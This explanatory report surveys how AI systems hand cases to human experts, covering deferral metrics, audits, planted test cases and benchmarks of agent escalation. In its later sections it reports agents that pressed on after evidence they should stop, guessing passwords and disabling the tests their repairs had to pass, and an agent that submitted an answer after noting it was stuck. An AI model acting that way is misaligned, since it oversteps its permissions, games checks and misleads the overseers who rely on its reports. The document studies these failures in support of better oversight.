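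Letting people write standing rules in advance, a seemingly similar solution, did badly in one trial. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email and travel. Some approved or denied each action, some relied on automated review, and others wrote rules first. Salerno and colleagues report that the written rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up. The study took about 15 minutes, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

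Batching reduces interruptions by presenting several decisions together. A user might approve a plan instead of each command in it, or a nurse might review non-urgent messages twice a day. Batching mustn't delay a case that could become dangerous while it waits. It also shouldn't leave every decision to the end of a task, when mistakes are harder to undo. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, but this doesn't show that they caught more mistakes.

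Grouping helps when many alerts have the same cause. If 20 faulty sensors produce 600 of the 990 false alerts in the opening example, grouping those alerts by sensor replaces 600 reviews with 20. That leaves 500 reviews in total and raises the share that involve real alerts from 8% to 18%. But a real alert from a faulty sensor could go unnoticed in its group. The designer can reduce this risk by showing the most serious alert in each group and separating any that look different.

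An alert budget limits how many cases reviewers receive in a day. Suppose 90 of 1,080 alerts are real, and the 300 highest-scoring alerts include 75 of those. Reviewers who catch 90% of the real cases they see would find about 68 with a budget of 300. If they reviewed all 1,080 alerts and their catch rate fell to 70%, they would find only 63. With these figures, reviewers find more real cases under the budget whenever reviewing every alert would lower their catch rate below 75%.

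A fixed daily limit on escalations works worst when dangerous cases surge. If an outbreak triples their number, many of them will not reach an expert. The limit should therefore rise when more staff are available, and cases that meet a hard trigger should be escalated regardless.

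## How can deferral behaviour be measured?

Changing a threshold or an alert budget changes which cases reach the expert. Organisations often judge such a change by the accuracy of the whole system, but two systems can be equally accurate even if one sends the expert far more cases that didn't need her.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an AI and an expert each answer the same 100 cases, and the organisation later learns the correct answers. Two handoff rules, A and B, use the same AI and the same expert but send her different cases:

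| | All cases | Handed over by rule A | Handed over by rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 10 | 36 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Only the expert right | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 60 |

The AI alone would be right on 80 cases and the expert alone on 76. With rule A, the combined system is right on 86: the 62 that both get right, 15 that only the AI gets right and the rule leaves with the AI, and 9 that only the expert gets right and the rule sends to her. With rule B, the system is also right on 86 (62 + 12 + 12), but the expert has to review 60 cases instead of 25. If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, as before, rule A costs 305 and rule B costs 340.

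A missed deferral is a case that the AI decides wrongly and the expert would have got right. Rule A has 5 of these and rule B has 2. A needless deferral is a case sent to the expert that the AI would have got right. Rule A has 13 of these and rule B has 42. Some needless deferrals do harm because the expert replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, which happens 3 times with rule A and 6 times with rule B.

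The best achievable result is 94 correct cases, because neither the AI nor the expert is right on the other 6. Rule A falls 8 short because it misses 5 useful deferrals and makes 3 harmful ones. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) calculates this maximum for every deferral rate and calls the result the oracle deferral curve. The oracle first defers the cases that only the expert gets right, then those that both get right or both get wrong, and finally those that only the AI gets right. In the example, accuracy rises from 80% to 94% over the first 14 deferrals, stays there until the 82nd, and then falls to 76%.

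Random deferral provides a lower benchmark. Handing over 25 cases at random would give an expected accuracy of 79%, so rule A is 7 points above random deferral and 8 points below the oracle. No real system is likely to match the oracle, because the oracle knows the answers in advance. Nalisnick and colleagues also show that if the expert relies on information the system doesn't have, a rejector can't fully identify the cases where she is better.

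To compare systems, an evaluator should divide the number of mistakes of each kind by the number of chances to make them. Rule A fails to defer 5 of the 14 cases that only the expert gets right (36%) and needlessly defers 13 of the 80 that the AI gets right (16%). *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pair of rates for language models. All 16 systems it tested answered when they should have abstained at a higher rate than they abstained when they should have answered.

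### Results at every coverage

The table describes each rule at a single threshold. An evaluator can compare other thresholds by plotting results against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) calls the risk on such a curve selective risk. It is usually the error rate among the cases the AI settles. For rule A, this is 8/75, or about 11%, at 75% coverage. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk across all coverages.

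That average gives a lot of weight to a single confident mistake. Suppose an AI gets one of ten cases wrong and settles them in order of confidence. The average selective risk is about 8% if the mistake is its fifth most confident answer, but 29% if it is the most confident, because at the lowest coverage the AI settles only that case and has an error rate of 100%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) recommends dividing the number of mistakes by all cases instead of only the settled ones. The two averages are then 6% and 10%, which better reflects how much harm the mistake could do.

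Both measures describe only the AI's own answers. To evaluate a handoff, the curve has to show the accuracy or cost of the AI and the expert together, preferably beside a simple alternative. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) sent a small model's least confident answers to a larger model, Gemma 4 31B-it. On 1,218 test prompts, it found no difference between a deferral rule learned from data and deferring the answers with the lowest probability. At each of four deferral rates, the uncertainty range ruled out a difference of more than half a percentage point.

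Two systems can also change places along the curve. Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods, including these two, on chest X-rays:

| Coverage | Softmax method of Cao and colleagues | Separate models of the AI's and the expert's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| 70% | 72.6% | 90.0% |
| 100% | 51.2% | 84.2% |

The softmax method's lead at 30% coverage is about four images in a test set of roughly 880, so it may be due to chance. At 70% coverage, the same method is 17 points behind because its classifier was right only about half the time without an expert's help (bottom row). A hospital that tested both systems at 30% coverage would see little difference between them until a staff shortage forced it to raise coverage.

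An average over the curve would hide this too. *READY or Not* uses the area under the curve to summarise how well a system routes cases, but bases the decision to deploy on reliability, oversight and cost at the operating point the company will use.

Some points on a curve may be hard to reach in practice. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that small changes in the threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump until the system deferred everything. Two learned deferral models in the same study deferred the right images at low deferral rates, but one got worse at choosing them beyond about 15% deferral and the other beyond about 40%. An evaluator should therefore test thresholds on both sides of the intended one.

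### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table of 100 cases requires the correct answer, the AI's answer and the expert's answer for every case. An organisation with a live system rarely has all three. Under rule A, the expert never sees the 75 cases the AI settles. If the correct answers come in later, the organisation learns that the AI got 67 right and 8 wrong. It doesn't learn that the expert would have got 5 of those 8 right, so it can't count its missed deferrals. Needless deferrals are easier to count, as long as the system stores the AI's answer before handing a case over.

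Often, evaluators never learn the correct answers. This is the selective labels problem, which banks face with transactions below their alert thresholds. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates the problem with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court.

If an organisation recorded the expert's decision as the correct answer, she would appear to be right on every case she received, and rule A's measured accuracy would rise from 86% to 92% without any decision improving.

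De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard statistical adjustments for biased samples often fail here, even if the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. These adjustments typically give extra weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the cases with unknown outcomes, and a fixed threshold may leave no such cases. The paper proposes using the consistency of experts' decisions to make up for some of the missing outcomes. This is risky if the experts share a blind spot.

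The problem is worse when the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, for certain ways of counting errors, researchers can determine only a range of possible results. Differences between experts may narrow that range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a case whose outcome is unknown might have had a known outcome if someone else had handled it. Suppose one nurse calls back 30% of patients and another calls back 10%. If the clinic assigns patients to them at random, researchers can use the first nurse's extra calls to see what the second is missing.

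### The effect of a deferral

Palomba and colleagues treat deferral like a medical treatment and estimate how much it changes the chance of a correct decision. The evaluator needs the correct answers for a set of test cases, but needs the expert's answers only for the deferred cases.

If the AI's answers to those cases are also available, the effect of deferral can be calculated directly by scoring each deferral +1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the AI is right, and 0 otherwise. The average effect per deferred case is (9 − 3)/25, or 24 percentage points, for rule A and (12 − 6)/60, or 10 points, for rule B. Multiplying each effect by the share of cases deferred gives the gain over the AI alone, which is 6 points for both rules. The gains are equal because rule B defers more cases, although rule A selects them much better.

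The researchers applied this to one synthetic and four real datasets. On texts labelled for hate speech, the best system deferred about a tenth of cases and raised overall accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%. On the deferred texts alone, the human was right 29.5 percentage points more often than the AI. On photographs of galaxies, deferral lowered accuracy at coverages below 70%. At 80% and 90% coverage, the system did slightly better than the AI alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

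Sometimes the AI's answers to deferred cases are missing, perhaps because running the model is expensive or its owner won't disclose them to an auditor. The evaluator can then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just either side of the threshold. Those cases have nearly the same score, but the AI decided some of them and the expert decided the others. The method fits a line to the results on each side and measures the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

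effect at the threshold = expert's accuracy just past it − AI's accuracy just before it

Suppose the AI is right on 80% of the cases it only just kept, and the expert is right on 88% of those she only just received. The effect of handing over is then 8 points, so handing over slightly more cases would raise accuracy. If reviews were free, the best threshold would be where the effect is zero. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the best threshold is where the effect is 1/20, or 5 points. The same comparison works for a hospital that has an AI take over some of its doctors' cases and has no doctor's answer for those cases.

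The method assumes that neither the AI's accuracy nor the expert's would jump at the threshold if the same party decided the cases on both sides. This could fail if experts try harder on cases they know the AI has deferred. It also fails if people can manipulate their scores, as customers do when they keep deposits just below a reporting limit. Palomba and colleagues recommend checking whether unusually many cases lie on one side of the threshold, whether the two groups differ in ways that deferral couldn't have caused, and whether similar gaps appear at false thresholds. These tests can expose a violation but can't rule one out. The galaxy data failed some of them, partly because most scores clustered around one value.

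Both versions also assume that deferring one case doesn't affect the result of another. This assumption fails when experts get tired, so the estimated effect applies only at roughly the current workload.

It can also be difficult to find enough cases near the threshold. With about 10,000 synthetic test cases, the method worked as intended. The estimated effect was −36 points at 20% coverage and +49 points at 60%, and it changed from negative to positive between 40% and 50%, where the system was most accurate. On the real datasets, which had about 880 to 5,000 test cases, most estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate also applies only at the threshold, although an organisation that has used several thresholds on similar cases may be able to estimate the effect between them.

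### Tests in the field

The missing answers are easier to obtain if the organisation plans for them:

| Method | What it reveals about the AI | About the expert | About the handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Accuracy on current cases | Accuracy without the AI | Which cases the rule would defer |
| Random audit of settled cases | Errors that nobody noticed | Whether she would have done better | How many deferrals the rule missed |
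| Planted cases | Whether it hands over a known danger | Whether she recognises it | Where in the process the case is lost |
| Randomised deployment | Little by itself | Performance with the real workload | Whether the whole procedure improves results |

In a silent trial, the AI processes real cases as they arrive, but the staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than chance. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After it corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials.

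Silent trials are especially useful for designing a handoff because the expert decides every case and the system records the AI's answer to each one. If the correct answers become known, the hospital can fill in the whole table and draw the curve for any threshold. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 relevant articles from 2015 to 2025. Most reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described checking the AI's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. There are no formal guidelines yet, but an international project is preparing some, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

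A silent trial can't show how people will respond to the system. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can't directly show that the system reduces workload or reporting time. Experts also see their ordinary mix of cases during the trial, so their accuracy may change once they receive only the deferred ones.

After launch, random audits can replace some of the lost information. An expert answers a sample of the cases the AI settled, without seeing the AI's answers. Some of her disagreements with the AI will be her own errors. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of these cases, the expert is wrong on 5%, and each case has two possible answers. In a sample of 400, they would disagree on about 24 cases, but the AI would be wrong on only about 4. Someone else has to resolve the disagreements, because counting them all as AI errors would overstate the AI's error rate almost six times.

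Random audits rarely find very uncommon dangers, so some organisations plant test examples. The longest-established system is in airport security, where threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into images of passengers' bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. The UK version of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires airports that use the system for on-the-job training to have a library of at least 6,000 images, showing at least 1,500 different threats, and to evaluate each screener every six months.

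In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images. Based on the screeners' ratings, 34% of the planted images contained a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic situation. If screeners learn to spot the flaws, the 88% figure overstates how many real weapons they would catch.

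Planting cases also changes the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in displays that always contained one and gave feedback on them. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. A clinic that plants only messages about chest pain may therefore improve its nurses' detection of chest pain but learn little about how well they recognise sepsis.

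The point where a planted case enters the process also determines which steps the test measures. Suppose a clinic puts 200 invented urgent messages into the AI's inbox. If the AI hands over 160 and the nurse recognises 144 of those as urgent, the process catches 72%, with 40 messages missed by the AI and 16 by the nurse. Had the clinic put the messages directly into the nurse's queue, it would have measured only her recognition rate of 90%. Staff must be able to withdraw a planted case before anyone sends an ambulance.

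A similar test could show whether an organisation's human oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with studies in which researchers record whether overseers monitoring a system for a set time detect its errors and correctly override them. Such studies provide much better evidence but need expertise in running experiments.

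Only randomised deployment directly tests whether a handoff rule improves results. It doesn't require a record of what the expert would have done on each case, because the control group shows what happens without the rule. Han, Acosta and colleagues found in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main measure. That share may be too high, since researchers are less likely to publish disappointing trials. A trial of a whole procedure, such as the MASAI trial of breast screening, doesn't show whether a different threshold would have worked better.

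Randomising individual patients can give a misleading answer if both groups share the same experts, since a rule that sends those experts too many cases will slow down the control group too. Researchers can avoid this with a cluster trial, which *Artificial intelligence needs better health systems to reduce inequalities* describes as randomising whole clinics or hospitals. A cluster trial needs more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. With 20 clinics of 500 patients each and a correlation within clinics of only 0.01, the 10,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,670 randomised individually.

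An organisation can also randomise a small number of cases near the threshold, sending some to the expert and leaving others with the AI. If the threshold is close to the best one, the two choices have almost the same expected loss, so randomising does little harm. The experiment should exclude cases that meet a hard trigger.

### Groups and changes over time

Deferral can have a positive average effect without helping every group. Palomba and colleagues calculated its effect separately for men and women in the chest X-ray data. When the AI decided 80% of cases, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred cases by 26 points for men, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that the system benefits male patients but not female ones.

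That conclusion is too strong. The estimate for women was still 14.5 points and, judging by the reported p-values, a gap this large between the sexes would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The result is a good reason to collect more cases from women. An evaluator who plans to compare groups needs enough deferred cases in each, which may mean auditing smaller groups at a higher rate.

Any of these measurements can also go out of date after the system is released. The kidney model failed because its patients and images had changed. A software update can also alter the AI, and the expert's accuracy can drift. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, suggest tracking the volume of alerts, how often clinicians override them, and differences in performance between groups. Even if the deferral rate stays at 25% every month, the system may be getting worse at choosing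 which cases to hand over.

Audits detect such a decline slowly. Suppose a system settles 8,000 cases a month with a 1% error rate, and the organisation audits 400 of them each month and investigates if it finds nine or more errors. If the error rate stayed the same, the organisation would have a false alarm about once every four years. If the error rate doubled, each audit would have only about a 40% chance of triggering an investigation. The organisation would take two or three months on average to notice, and by then the system would have made about 200 extra errors.

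Once the alarm sounds, the organisation has to find the cause. It can rerun a fixed set of old cases through the AI. If the answers differ from before, the model has changed, and if they don't, the incoming cases have probably changed. Planted cases can show whether the expert is catching less than before. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice, so it isn't clear how many would notice such a decline.

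## Do language models escalate when they should?

An AI agent, a language model that can use software to carry out a task, has more options than a classifier that settles a case or defers it. The agent can ask a question and carry on, pause for approval, finish the part it is sure of, or hand over the whole task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that every action also involves a hidden decision about whether to escalate. For example, an agent that edits a file has chosen not to ask first.

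### Reading a model's confidence

A classifier gives a score for each possible answer, but a designer usually has to infer how confident a language model is. The simplest method is to ask the model. In the test of psychiatric triage by chatbots, however, the chatbots reported "high" confidence in nearly every answer, including those that missed emergencies.

A designer can also use token probabilities to decide when a model should escalate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Probability spread over many tokens indicates uncertainty about what to write, but this may only be uncertainty about how to phrase a correct answer. A model can also assign high probability to every token in a wrong answer. Shaikh (2026) notes in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that many commercial services withhold these probabilities or return them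 only once the answer is complete.

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. This takes more computation, and it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. It can also lead to unnecessary questions for the user. *CONTRA* (2026) examines an earlier method that asks the user a question when several programs written for the same request behave differently. That method asked many unnecessary questions, while models left to decide when to ask often missed necessary ones. *CONTRA* instead checks whether different answers to a proposed question would change what the program does. It had the highest F1 score with all four coding agents tested.

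Long tasks complicate the choice of threshold. If 2% of steps exceed an uncertainty threshold and the steps are independent, 64% of 50-step tasks will exceed it at least once. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate computers, therefore sets the threshold using the highest score in each task, so that the share of tasks escalated matches a chosen target.

### Where each model draws the line

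DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and the accuracy of a simple prediction rule (for example, 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan), then made a prediction. In the second, it chose whether to act on that prediction or escalate to a person. Stating the rule's accuracy helped separate the model's willingness to escalate from its estimate of its own ability.

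The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy and found where the line crossed 50%. If a model followed the cost-based rule, this crossing point would also reveal how many reviews it treats an error as being worth, which the last column gives:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
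| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | No finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

A figure above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. The line is a simplification, because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

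None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't mention costs, but the organisation didn't choose them. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 points without changing any setting. Model size doesn't predict how readily a model escalates, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalated less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

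The researchers then left out the accuracy statement to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loan cases both without the statement and when the statement gives an accuracy of 85%, they infer that its own estimate is also 85%. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The measure is indirect because it assumes that leaving out the statement changes nothing else about how the model decides.

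A model's confidence can be about right on average but far off on particular types of cases. GPT-5-mini's estimated confidence averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment.

### Teaching a model the threshold

The researchers also tested whether models could follow a threshold that someone else had chosen. They told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the best threshold at 75%, and varied how much the models could reason before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice:

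| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor the cost statement helped Qwen much on its own. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less. The cost statement helped GPT-5-mini even at its lowest reasoning setting, possibly because that setting still allows some reasoning.

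Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model then made the lower-cost choice in every case, except for an error where the two costs were equal. It did as well on the film data, which it hadn't seen in training.

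Without the accuracy statement, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%. A figure in that range often leads to the right choice when an error costs twice as much as a review (a threshold of 50%) or 20 times as much (95%). When an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75% and the exact figure matters. There the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

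The training had therefore taught the model to apply the rule but not to judge its own accuracy. A designer with a reliable accuracy figure for each type of case could use ordinary software to compare that figure with the threshold, without fine-tuning, but getting the figure for a new case is harder.

All eight models are older or smaller than today's best, so their thresholds are weak evidence about current systems. The test is simple enough for an organisation to repeat on its own model before deployment and after each update.

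### Tasks that need a question

Newer tests give agents longer tasks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential facts removed or obscured. One task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". Another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones. The agent can question a simulated colleague, a second language model that supplies a missing fact only if asked about it.

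Most of the gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the information it needs.

The four models tested solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the facts, but 4% to 24% when they had to ask for the missing ones. The GPT models rarely asked and relied on wrong assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks, but many of its questions were too broad. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

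Those results are from April 2026, and scores have since risen sharply. By early December, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Grok 4.7 at 76.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%. The margins of error are about four to five points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 24% in the original results and 38% on the leaderboard.

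These scores appear to count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeds, so they overstate how well an agent does when a user runs it only once. If attempts at the same task are independent, a score of 77% could mean a success rate per attempt anywhere from 39% to 77%. The test conditions also favour asking, because every task has something missing and the instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent will avoid asking unnecessary questions when a request is clear.

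*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail. An agent must get both right to score, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should not. Models were hardly more careful when a mistake would change something, such as by sending an email, than when the user only wanted information. Sometimes the warning came too late, as when agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. But when the problem emerged during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had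 received the information that should have stopped it.

These tests date from July and don't include the models that now lead HiL-Bench. It isn't clear whether those models are better at telling the two kinds of task apart or only ask more often.

### Carrying on after the evidence is in

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, measured the same failure step by step. They asked eight models to make software repairs that were possible in principle, then introduced obstacles, such as denying the agent permission to change the files it needed to repair. For each obstacle, they defined what evidence would show that only outside help could remove it.

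Agents obtained enough evidence to stop in 98.6% of such runs, after seven or eight steps on average. They then took about 39 more actions, and 34% of runs continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests that their repair had to pass. Every unsafe action the researchers detected came after the agent had that evidence.

Giving agents a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that hit the limit to 6.7%. Among runs with enough evidence, the share that went on to an unsafe action fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents could already end a task by reporting that they hadn't verified the result, so the original problem wasn't simply that they had no way to stop. The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

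The effect also depended on the model. Kimi K2.5, which had usually run to the limit, mostly stopped doing so, while the smaller Qwen3-Coder used the tool in only 20% of the runs that needed it. For Qwen3-Coder, the researchers added a simple monitor that detected telltale combinations of errors and reminded the agent to review what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, escalations rose from 16% to 43%. The test then removed the obstacle after each accepted escalation, and the share of successful repairs rose from 8% to 22%. Performance on tasks without obstacles hardly changed.

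The tool made escalation easier, but in ten runs agents that had it gave up on faults that would have cleared if they had tried again. Nine of those runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. Almost all handoff messages included the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% lacked a full account of what the agent had already done or checked. That percentage is approximate because another language model assessed the messages.

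### How often agents ask real users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when customers used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

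Independent data are less favourable. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to publish. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. The researchers were surprised that the agent stopped so much less often than in Anthropic's data. The two studies covered different users and periods, and both used language models to classify events, so the gap may not reflect a change in the agent.

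Neither study shows whether the agent asked at the right moments. Many requests are short and clear, so 3% could be reasonable. Users may also be correcting programming errors that no question would have prevented. To find out, researchers would have to count how many corrections in a sample concerned something the agent could have asked about.

Models also differ in how often they ask questions without prompting. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of long office tasks. Claude asked far less often, and never more than once. Across the models, 72% of first questions came between a quarter and half of the way through the task.

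### Handing over to a stronger model

The recipient of an escalation can also be another model. Shaikh proposes Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model keeps a running estimate of whether its answer will be right and hands over to a larger one if the estimate falls too low. Each new token updates the estimate:

new odds of success = old odds × (how common the signal is in successes ÷ how common it is in failures)

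Suppose the model starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5. If it then produces a pattern of uncertainty that is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall to 0.75, or a 43% chance. At the end of the answer, the system applies the earlier threshold for a fallible expert, treating the larger model as the expert. Before then, it also weighs the cost of continuing against the value of waiting for more evidence.

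Shaikh tried a simplified version, with a fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62% alone and the larger one 81%. The combination solved 75%, handing over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer. It generated about as many tokens as the small model alone but cost more, because the larger model's tokens are more expensive.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss wrong answers that show no sign of uncertainty. In a simulation, making 30% of failures look like successes cut accuracy from 95% to 86% and reduced handovers, even though more were needed. A larger model also can't supply a fact that only the user knows, such as what counts as a quick pit stop. The method therefore suits tasks that are too hard for the small model, and other tasks still need a person.

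### Does training discourage asking?

Chen and colleagues attribute agents' persistence to training that rewards finished tasks. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't compare different ways of training the same model. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect support, finding that newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at completing tasks but worse at recognising when not to complete them.

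In newer Claude and Gemini models, by contrast, correct abstention rose by 13 and 22 points. This gain, rather than better task completion, raised the share of pairs they got right. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, but companies change many things between models, so these trends don't show how much any one kind of training contributed.

The effect of rewarding completion on how often a model asks questions probably depends on the training tasks. Asking only wastes a step if every task is fully specified and nobody is there to answer, but the same reward encourages asking when the agent can't finish without a missing fact.

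Trinh and colleagues tested a more direct reward on Qwen3 32B, using 120 training tasks. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a missing fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks that it hadn't seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that what it learned wasn't specific to one field.

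Leaving aside the final reward, these rewards favor asking a question if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, since at 25% the expected reward (0.25 × 0.3) equals the expected penalty (0.75 × 0.1). A company whose experts are busy might want a larger penalty for irrelevant questions.

There is less evidence on training that rewards users' approval. It could discourage models from asking questions, because questions interrupt people and a confident wrong answer may get a good rating before anyone finds the mistake. Trinh and colleagues argue that it doesn't penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. But users sometimes want to be involved. In a small study mentioned earlier, they preferred to confirm steps during a task rather than once at the end, and the developers in the *SWE-chat* data objected to nearly half of what their agents did. Researchers could test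 the effect directly by training the same model with and without users' ratings, then comparing how often each version asks questions when a request is clear and when something is missing.
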